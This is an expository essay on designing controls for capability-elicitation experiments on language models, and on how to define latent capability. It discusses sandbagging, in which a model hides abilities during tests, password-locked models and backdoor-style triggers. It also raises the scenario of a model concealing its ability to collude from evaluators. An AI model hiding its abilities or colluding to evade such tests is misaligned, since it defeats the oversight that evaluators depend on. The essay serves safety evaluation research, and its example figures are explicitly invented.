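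A model never trained on a skill can also serve as a control. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two gave practically the same outputs, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. A randomly initialised model that had learned to imitate the English one was about as slow as the English one. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the skill to relearn. No behavioural test could have told the models apart before the fine-tuning, but how fast they learned depended on their earlier training.

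For larger models, researchers use substitutes for repeating pretraining. *FIT to Forget* (2026) invents new data, checks that the model doesn't know it, and fine-tunes one copy on all of it and another on only the part that the model should keep, so the second copy has never seen the rest. This takes much less compute, but Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that fine-tuned facts can behave differently from pretrained ones. A false-positive rate measured on invented facts may therefore not apply to knowledge from pretraining.

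Ordinary models can also improve a lot with fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Their auditors had to tell password-locked models from harmless ones. Fine-tuning on one demonstration per task always brought out the hidden abilities, but it also raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. That gain is a false positive for sandbagging, since nobody had hidden the model's abilities, but it may still reflect latent ability, because even a harmless model may perform below its best on a first attempt. To tell whether fine-tuning had elicited the ability or taught it, the auditors would have needed a model that couldn't answer the questions at all.

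### Why transfer to other tasks can mislead

The auditors hoped to use transfer to identify locked models. They reasoned that removing a hidden restriction should help on many tasks, while ordinary training should help on only one. This worked for Cedar, a model with a broad lock. Training it on one answer to a science question raised its score by 17 points on a set of hacking challenges and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe. But a harmless reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, also improved on other tasks. Training it on a single coding transcript raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as training on a transcript from the reasoning tasks did. The transfer alone doesn't show whether the coding transcript taught the model a general habit, such as checking its work, or elicited one that it already had.

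A latent ability can also be too narrow to transfer. Oak, another locked model, underperformed only on the hacking challenges. Training on a reasoning transcript raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score, whereas one demonstration of a hacking challenge raised its hacking score by about 35 points. An evaluator who relied on transfer would have missed this ability, even though it was easy to elicit directly.

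Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, and the demonstration raised it by about 22 points more than that. Some of the excess may be taught ability, and some may be latent ability that the password didn't unlock. The auditors also kept the stage of training with the largest gain on the evaluation, which inflates the figure. Even when a model certainly has a hidden ability, the gain from an intervention can be a poor measure of how much ability was hidden.

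It is unclear which results from artificially hidden abilities carry over to naturally hidden ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gives several reasons to expect natural ones to be harder to elicit. The researchers had specially trained the strong behaviour before locking it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. On two of four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved accuracy, so some of the locks were fragile. The researchers also trained small transformers with the lock from the start instead of adding it by fine-tuning, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, although the number was still small.

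Deeb and Roger's results suggest the opposite, because retraining recovered the other facts but not the artificial ones. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the experiment, Roger considers it plausible that fine-tuning leaves shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A reader suggested instead that a model memorises each random birthday separately, so retraining on some can't help with the rest. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events also seem unrelated, yet retraining recovered those. If the reader is right, the test works best on facts that share some structure, which are also the facts most likely to leak.

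It is also uncertain how closely the retraining material has to match the missing knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), training on unrelated data almost completely restored an unlearned model's performance. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades retraining texts by their relevance, reports that even loosely related text can recover some knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as an overlooked cause of such recoveries. If so, a retraining set could fail because its sentences have the wrong form, even though the model still has the knowledge. An evaluator who finds no recovery should try several kinds of text before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

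Another reader of Roger's post imagined a perfect tool that removes everything about Harry Potter from a model but leaves a hole of the same shape. A little fine-tuning on the books might then let the model fill in the rest, and it would appear to have known it all along. Roger replied that a hole so easily filled may itself be a form of stored information. The objection is weak for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birth year, which a model can't infer from its other knowledge. It is much more serious for skills, because a model that knows enough about programming could learn to spot the security flaw from a few examples and then pass a held-out test on related flaws.

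## How are the controls combined on one result?

Each control described so far fails to rule out at least one explanation for a gain, so an evaluator needs several controls to judge it. The following example and its figures are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether a model has latent knowledge of memory errors, a common kind of security flaw. The test has 500 questions, each with a piece of code and four possible answers. The evaluator freezes the model, tunes a soft prompt on 800 other questions of the same kind, and runs four controls.

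| Run | Constructed score (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 |
| Frozen model, no soft prompt | 31 |
| Frozen model with the soft prompt | 58 |
| Same tuning on a random-weight copy | 27 |
| Classifier trained only on the text of the questions | 38 |
| Soft prompt tuned on just 16 questions | 55 |
| Full soft prompt, tested on unrelated topics | 54 |

With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for each measured score is about four percentage points either way.

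### What each score rules out

When asked plainly about memory errors, the frozen model scores 31%, barely better than guessing. It may lack the knowledge, or a bias in its answers, such as nearly always choosing option A, may hide it.

The rise to 58% is far too large to be due to chance. The test questions are new, so the prompt can't have stored their answers. It could still have taught the model a rule, exploited patterns in the wording, or elicited knowledge the model already had.

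The random-weight copy's 27% is within the margin of error of guessing, so the architecture and the optimiser probably can't produce the gain by themselves. But the trained model may still have learned something from the labels, since it may learn more easily than the random copy. The search may also have failed on the random copy for technical reasons.

The classifier scored 38%, 13 points above guessing, by using patterns in the wording. The soft prompt may have used them too, so the evaluator can't attribute the whole gain to the model's knowledge. Still, 58% is well above 38%, and wording patterns could explain the whole gain only if the model also found subtler ones that the classifier missed.

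With 16 questions, the prompt already achieves 24 of the 27 points. Sixteen four-way labels contain at most 32 bits, which is far too few to teach a body of knowledge about memory errors but could still convey a short rule. The evaluator should train the text classifier on the same 16 questions to see whether it stays near 25%, and count any labels used to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training.

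The unrelated topics are encryption and network protocols, and the frozen model also scores 31% on them. The tuning questions contained no facts about these topics, so the 54% score weakens the idea that the labels supplied the answers. It also weakens the explanation based on wording, if the text classifier fails on the new topics. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) ran this kind of check on published probes that detect whether a statement is true. On statements comparing numbers, a classifier that used only the wording scored 97% to 99%. When Garg trained it on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 97%.

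Elicitation is therefore the best explanation for most of the gain. The main alternative is that the 16 labels taught the model a general skill, such as comparing all four options before answering, but the facts about encryption would still have to come from the weights. A separate check is needed to show whether the prompt works through unusual activations.

### Subtracting the control's gain

Difference-in-differences combines two of these runs in one number, the gain on the trained model minus the gain on the control model:

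D = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T₀ and T₁ are the trained model's scores without and with the soft prompt, and C₀ and C₁ are the control's. If the random-weight copy scores 25% without the prompt, D is (58 − 31) − (27 − 25) = 25 points. If the four scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for D is about 17 to 33 points.

The evaluator should measure C₀ instead of assuming it equals chance. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), four models with random weights scored between 11.6% and 24.3% on a test where guessing gives 20%. If the copy in the example started at 18%, D would be only 18 points.

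A trained model with no knowledge of memory errors might have learned more than the random copy did, so a D of 25 points doesn't mean that the prompt elicited 93% of the gain.

Gains also need not be additive. Suppose the frozen model knows many of the answers but nearly always chooses option A, and the soft prompt teaches it to stop. There is no correct way to divide the 27-point gain between the model's knowledge and the change in habit, because neither would produce any of it alone.

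Subtracting several controls is even less reliable, because they can measure the same thing and so remove it twice. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* examines how well an untrained GPT-2 XL predicts recorded brain responses to text. Two simple features, word position and word rate, accounted for over 98% of what the untrained model explained. In the constructed example, subtracting both the random copy's 2 points and the classifier's 13 would leave 12, but the 2 points may already be part of the 13.

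The evaluator can learn more by comparing answers question by question, because the share of questions that only the prompted model gets right can't be worked out from the two totals. It could be anywhere from 20%, if the model gets right everything the classifier does, to 58%, if the two succeed on entirely different questions. Hewitt and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a representation encodes only the part-of-speech information that the word itself doesn't determine. Subtracting the baseline would give this representation a negative score, although it contains exactly the information of interest.

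Floor and ceiling effects distort D as well. Suppose a trained model rises from 60% to 85% while its control rises from 25% to 50%. Both gain 25 points, so D is zero, but the trained model eliminates 63% of its errors and the control only 33%. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) makes the general point that two effects can be equal on one scale and unequal on another. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) uses "compression" for differences that arise only because the same underlying change moves a probability by different amounts from different starting points.

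One remedy is to use log odds, log [p / (1 − p)], as *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) does in one version of its method. In the constructed example, adding the control's change in log odds to the trained model's starting value predicts a score of 33.3%, compared with 33% on the ordinary scale. The choice of scale hardly matters here because the control's score barely changed. It could determine the result if the control improved a lot from a different starting score than the trained model's.

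Log odds don't correct for guessing, because they treat 0% as the floor when guessing alone scores 25%. Near 25%, a random copy can become slightly more confident in the right answers without choosing them more often. The evaluator should therefore also record the probability each model gives to the right answer. Errors in the answer key also limit how high a score can go, which shrinks the gain of any model already close to that limit.

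### What makes a control fair

If an evaluator spends much longer tuning the real prompt than the control, the difference between their results partly reflects tuning effort. When Arora and colleagues tried three learning rates for DAS on their smallest model, the average effect was 1.63 at the lowest, 3.91 at the middle one and 4.02 at the highest. The best settings can also differ between models. For linear probes, the best penalty on large weights was ten times as strong for the 31-million-parameter model as for the 14-million-parameter one, and ten times as strong again for the 70-million-parameter one. The evaluator should therefore tune the learning rate and the starting vectors separately for the trained model and the random copy, with the same number of trials for each.

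The same applies to layers and strengths, and to the length and position of a soft prompt. Raj scanned every layer, then tried nine layers at eight nonzero strengths for each steering vector, but tested the null directions only at the layers chosen for the real vectors. This fairly tests whether the direction matters at the chosen layer, but it doesn't show how well a random direction could do after an equally thorough search.

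Random copies need activations of a realistic size, and how the weights are randomised affects that size. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia models with several random versions. Some had every weight matrix redrawn with the mean and variance of the trained one, while another used the model's weights from before training. On measures of how well sparse autoencoders worked, the redrawn versions were closer to the trained model. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training can greatly change the size of the weights.

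Matching the scale may not be enough. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues found in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that an untrained GPT-2 predicted brain responses well above chance with one standard initialisation, but not at all when every weight came from the same normal distribution. Changing that distribution's standard deviation made little difference. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and the final normalisation, redraws everything between them in two ways, and varies the scale of each. Because "untrained" can mean several things, an evaluator could do the same with fewer random copies and report all the results.

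Any shuffled-label control should use data as similar to the real data as possible. Besides a plain shuffle, *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses a stricter control for a model trained on another model's choices. This control keeps exactly the same set of answers and the same balance of easy and hard cases, but its labels match the real ones on only half the items.

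Each run also needs several random seeds. The control's 27% could be the average of five random copies that scored 25%, 25%, 26%, 26% and 33%. The average would then hide that the last copy is clearly above chance, and so that the tuning can sometimes teach a random network something. The confidence intervals above cover only the variation from which questions are in the test, so the evaluator should report the spread between seeds separately.

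A study also needs enough control runs to support its planned conclusion. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws for each kind of null direction. After correcting for three comparisons, the lowest possible p-value was about 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01. They then increased the number of draws to 320.

Finally, the evaluator should fix all choices before the final test, including which controls will count. Garg recommends stating the comparison before looking at any scores. Raj's frozen settings gave almost the same average gain in behaviour on new data as on the validation data, but they stayed within the limits on side effects much less reliably. Under the strictest limit, only 9 of 24 settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new data, so the other 15 would have looked like successes without a separate final test.

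### When controls disagree

In the constructed example, the random copy suggests that the tuning data can teach only 2 points, while the text classifier suggests at least 13. Zhong and colleagues found the same conflict on LAMA, and here too the higher figure is the better guide to what the data could teach. The 27% is still useful evidence about the architecture.

Sometimes a control produces the effect it should exclude. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether models already understand two ways of disturbing their activations or only learn to label them from examples. The researchers taught models with the correct names and then with the names swapped. A model that already understands the names should learn better when they are correct. In the control, which uses arbitrary names such as X and Y, swapping should make no difference.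 Qwen3-32B behaved as a model that already understood the names would, but for Gemma4-31B and Mistral-Small-24B, an apparent advantage could also appear with arbitrary names. The advantage of the correct names is therefore weak evidence that those two models already understood them.

A control can also fail to find an effect because the test is not sensitive enough. Luo and colleagues recommend that evaluators, before drawing a negative conclusion, add directions whose overlap with the real one is known and measure how much overlap the test can detect. For a soft prompt, the evaluator could run the whole procedure on a password-locked model and check that the procedure recovers the hidden ability.

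### If one score changes

Changing a single score in the constructed example can change the verdict:

| Run | Original (%) | Changed (%) | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-weight copy | 27 | 52 | The architecture and the tuning can produce nearly the whole gain, so it is poor evidence of knowledge from training |
| Text classifier | 38 | 56 | Wording could explain nearly all of the gain on memory errors, and the unrelated topics become the main evidence for elicitation |
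| 16 questions | 55 | 33 | The prompt needs many labels, which may have taught a general skill |
| Unrelated topics | 54 | 33 | The prompt's effect is narrow, and the labels may have taught a rule about memory errors |

In the last case, D is still 25 points, because the formula doesn't include the score on unrelated topics. But the evaluator no longer has the best evidence that the answers came from the weights. An experiment in *Beyond Owls* shows that teaching can produce this pattern. The researchers invented a function with a small random network, so the language model couldn't have known it. A steering vector trained on 48,000 examples worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed when the researchers added 0.5 to every input number.

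The constructed prompt needed only 16 examples, so teaching remains less likely than in that experiment. The model may have learned about memory errors but not about encryption. A score can also be low because the test is harder. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for a quantity the calculation required. When the data became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between what simple inputs could already predict and the best possible score before the change, and 82% after it.

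The evaluator could tune a new prompt on 16 questions about encryption and network protocols. If the model scores about 55% with this prompt on other questions from these topics, it can probably answer them, and the first prompt was too narrow to help. If the score again stays near 33%, the model may lack this knowledge, and the failed transfer is weak evidence about memory errors. The evaluator would then need to repeat the transfer test on a topic that the model is known to understand.

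## When should a gain count as latent capability?

Even if every control gave a clear result, two evaluators could disagree about whether the soft prompt for memory errors revealed a latent capability. One might use the term to mean that the frozen model could already find the right answers with a little more effort, and the other to mean that an attacker could get the model to find them.

Defining latent capability by the type of method leaves some cases undecided. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A tuned soft prompt fits both descriptions, because it is a prompt that an optimiser has trained. Vergara-Browne and colleagues examined another proposal, which counts only what a model can do after its final linear map is retrained. For Olmo3-7B on school math problems, this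 required long programs and still gave low accuracy. They see no reason to count only knowledge that a linear map can extract.

Better definitions depend on what the model can already reach, how much someone has to add, or what harm could result.

### What the model can already reach

Li and Liu count a gain as elicitation if the behaviour was already in the model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and optimisation. They need the word "practically" because softmax gives many token sequences a nonzero probability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would be odd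 to say that it can answer the question.

Li and Liu describe further training with a formula borrowed from the physics of free energy. Let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x. Training favours answers with a low energy E(x, y), which in reinforcement learning is the reward with its sign reversed. A penalty of strength β keeps the new distribution close to the old one. The best compromise is

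q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(−E(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each old probability by some factor, and an answer that started at exactly zero stays there.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The formula gives a success rate after training of 13% when β is 0.2 and 96% when β is 0.1. The model was already producing right solutions before training, though the gain could look like a new ability. Li and Liu call such a change tail reweighting and recommend checking for it by sampling the original model many more times.

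The formula doesn't determine where elicitation ends. With β at 0.04, it would raise a success rate of one in a billion to 99%. In practice, the model would first have to produce a correct solution for training to reward, so the limit depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring and the compute budget. They offer it as a diagnostic concept with no single agreed measure.

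A soft prompt, like training a model's weights, shifts probability between answers. The best argument for defining latent ability as what a model can already produce is that the evidence can come from the model without any intervention. If the untouched model sometimes writes a correct and complex solution, that solution can't have come from a tuned prompt.

Sampling is less informative for the four-option questions about memory errors, because repeated guessing soon produces the right answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a problem. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold and reliable enough to rule out lucky guesses above the higher one. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fall between them, so it would not yet count as capable by the paper's standard, although Li and Liu would probably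 consider the behaviour accessible.

Abilities that a model can reach only step by step are harder to classify. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each step right in one of ten attempts. It would write the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a checker confirmed each step before the model went on, the model would need about 200 single-step attempts on average. Li and Liu treat such cases as closer to creating a capability, because the search changes what the model can reach. But the model wrote every step, and the checker supplied only a few bits of information per step.

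A password-locked model is the hardest case for this definition. Without the password, it might never solve a difficult problem in any realistic number of samples, even though the ability is in its weights. Li and Liu could still call the ability accessible, since they allow some optimisation. But with enough optimisation, even an untrained network can learn addition, so their definition needs a limit on how much the optimiser may contribute.

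### How much someone has to add

Another answer is that the shorter the addition to the model needed to bring out an ability, the more latent the ability is. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can use the model to reach a score of δ. The main advantage of this definition is that it treats written prompts, training examples and added weights alike, and doesn't require a sharp line between latent and absent abilities.

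This definition also resolves some disagreements. Critics of the idea that models learn nearly everything in pretraining have shown that fine-tuning on a few examples often leaves a model well below its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that reaching a score of 70% may take very little added information even if reaching 95% takes a great deal. Evaluators should therefore state the score at which an ability is latent. But someone deciding whether to release a model also needs a cutoff, which the definition doesn't provide.

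Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how easy an ability is to reach by the length of the finished program that unlocks it, leaving out the work of finding that program. The hardest case for this measure is a short program that nobody can find. Suppose a developer locks an ability behind a random 128-bit password. A program that unlocks it needs only those 128 bits and a little code, so the ability counts as very easy to reach, even though guessing the password would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average.

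According to *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a system knows how to solve a task if it can produce a solution within a given amount of computation and with a given amount of outside information. The system's grasp of the task is the performance it can reach at different amounts of computation, with the information held fixed. A password-locked model has a poor grasp of the hidden task without the password and a good one with it. This description seems more accurate than calling the ability simply latent or absent.

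Sunehag also points out that people who say a model knows something may mean its weights alone or the whole workflow around it. If the system is only the frozen model, the soft prompt is outside help, but a system that includes the optimiser and the 800 tuning questions produced the prompt itself. Two evaluators can therefore disagree about what "the model" knows without disagreeing about any measurement.

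### What someone could bring out

An evaluator who has to prevent harm may care little about where an ability comes from. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The measure could be the number of backdoors inserted into a company's code each month. The best argument for ignoring the source of the ability is that a backdoor does the same damage whether an attacker elicited the skill or taught it.

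Redwood distinguishes two dangers. A person might modify or prompt the model to do harm, or the model might behave dangerously by itself when it receives certain inputs. The source of an ability matters much more for the second danger.

A developer can estimate what people could do with a model by having a red team play the attackers. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. If the team tunes a soft prompt on public data, the whole gain should count, because attackers could do the same. The gain may overstate the danger if the team uses expert labels that attackers can't get. The estimate can also become outdated, since no red team can represent everyone who will later improve the methods. A developer can repeat the evaluation if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it can't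 take back weights it has already published.

An evaluator who wants to estimate what a model might do by itself has to avoid teaching it the ability, because the model won't receive the evaluator's labels when it is in use. Redwood notes that even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully only when "2024" appears in its prompt. A high score after such training would be weak evidence of what the model would do without it. Training and testing on different tasks reduces this problem but can miss abilities the model is hiding. If a developer trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on five others, including colluding with other models, a model that hides only its ability to collude could still hide it during the test.

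Training a model to imitate people can also make the measured limit too low, because the model's own best strategy may be very different from theirs. Redwood gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

The hardest case for a risk-based definition is an ability that the attacker could get without this model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. For instance, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create malware itself. A risk evaluation measures what people can do with the model. If a public dataset could teach the same skill to any open model, the skill is dangerous but isn't a reason to single out one model. The evaluator should therefore compare what the attacker could do with and without this model.

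### Do random transformers already have the ability?

Whether a random transformer's success counts as latent capability depends on the question being asked. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network "can already perform the target task" and only needs a suitable encoding. An evaluator who uses the same network as a control would credit the success to the learned encoding and the architecture, since training never changed the intermediate layers.

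*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) examines the waterfall version of an old argument that almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. A waterfall turns each possible starting state into a final state. If we label those states suitably, we can interpret the waterfall as performing any rearrangement of a list of numbers, including one that represents good chess moves. Some philosophers conclude that what a computation is about always depends on an outside observer.

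The essay replies that we should try to play chess with the waterfall. We would have to encode each chess position as a starting state and then read a good move from the final state. Any efficient way to do this would almost certainly solve the chess problem itself. The essay conjectures that any chess program that uses the waterfall could do as well without it, in similar time and memory. We could test neural networks the same way, by removing the network and checking whether the encoding can do the task alone.

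On modular addition, the frozen random layers do contribute. Each input number's vector is the same whatever the other number is, so neither vector can contain the sum. The layers have to combine them, and they do so correctly even for pairs not in the training data. Zhong and Andreas are therefore right that the layers already contain a useful computation.

Zhong and Andreas found that the frozen layers can do the task under some encoding. An evaluator who wants to know what a language model has learned needs to ask instead whether training gave the model something that an untrained network lacks. A control tests this, and here it shows that training did not.

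Saying that a network can do a task "under some encoding" also means little unless we know which encodings are allowed. The 2011 essay points out that factoring a number would be trivial if the number were given as a list of its prime factors. Zhong and Andreas limit the encoding by giving each token a fixed vector. A soft prompt doesn't change how the question is encoded, but it can add a rule or a list of answers.

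None of the definitions gives a strong reason to call modular addition a latent capability of the random network. Without the trained embeddings, sampled answers would be little better than random. The embeddings contain far more information than a short program that does the addition without a network. An attacker would gain nothing from the ability, since any calculator can add.

### What if the model isn't trying?

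Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea in philosophy, that someone can do something if they would succeed at it by trying. In their version, a model has an ability if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model "tries" when its output is best explained as aimed at the task. They use the word for convenience and don't assume that the model has intentions.

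One proposed test is that the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 to every question, and the question is 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it would still be 57 if we changed 23 to 24, so the model wasn't adding.

This account explains why a score can change without any change in ability. Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to try the intended task. Training on human feedback can make it try harmful tasks less often, even though it could still do them. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, makes success more likely when the model does try.

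The account also supports looking for the best input for each model. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as a background condition and allow any rule for turning questions into inputs. Their definition of a model covers only inputs made of ordinary tokens, but soft prompts are a natural extension. The requirement to try rules out some misleading prompts. A prompt that makes BERT answer "bishop" for everyone fails because the answer doesn't change with the person. A prompt that detects one project's naming habits fails if renaming the variables changes the verdict on a piece of code.

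But a prompt that teaches the model how to recognise the security flaw would pass the conditional account's test, because repairing the flaw would change the model's answer and renaming the variables would not. The account can therefore distinguish a real ability from a coincidence, but not an elicited ability from a taught one. An evaluator who relied on it alone would count a well-taught rule as the model's own ability.

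The naming rule might still be useful to a company that only checks code from that project. Harding and Sharadin would credit the model with an ability specific to that setting, but not with a general ability to find the flaw. They compare the model to someone who has memorised a set of vases and can spot the forgeries among them, but not among any others.

On one view, fine-tuning creates a new model, so its success doesn't directly show what the original model could do. On the same view, success counts as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training, and the amount of compute needed could measure how difficult an ability is to elicit. This comparison can't be made for a random transformer, because it had no original training.

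The conditional account has trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. The model would seem to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, which they would measure by the probability of outputs that perform the action. This brings back Li and Liu's problem of deciding how small a probability is too small.

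### Which controls bear on which answer?

The most useful control depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Could the model already reach the answers? | Many samples without the intervention, compared with guessing; good written prompts; activation checks |
| How little information is enough? | Counts of labels, parameters and attempts; learning curves; a classifier that uses no language model |
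| Did training give this model the ability? | Random-weight copies; models trained without the relevant text; held-out facts |
| Could an attacker produce the ability? | The strongest intervention the attacker could afford, tried on this model and on others |
| Could the model show the ability by itself? | Held-out tasks, after checking on a password-locked model that the method can reveal hidden abilities |

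If a copy of the model with random weights does as well as the trained model, the trained weights contributed little to the attacker's result. This control can't show whether an attack would succeed, though, because the attacker will use the trained model.

In the constructed example, the result with 16 labelled questions is good evidence that the ability needs little added information, and an attacker with access to the weights could probably get that many questions. The evidence about what the frozen model can do on its own is weaker. The model scored 31% with one plain question format, and the evaluator didn't try other written prompts or check whether the model's most frequent answer over many samples was right more often.
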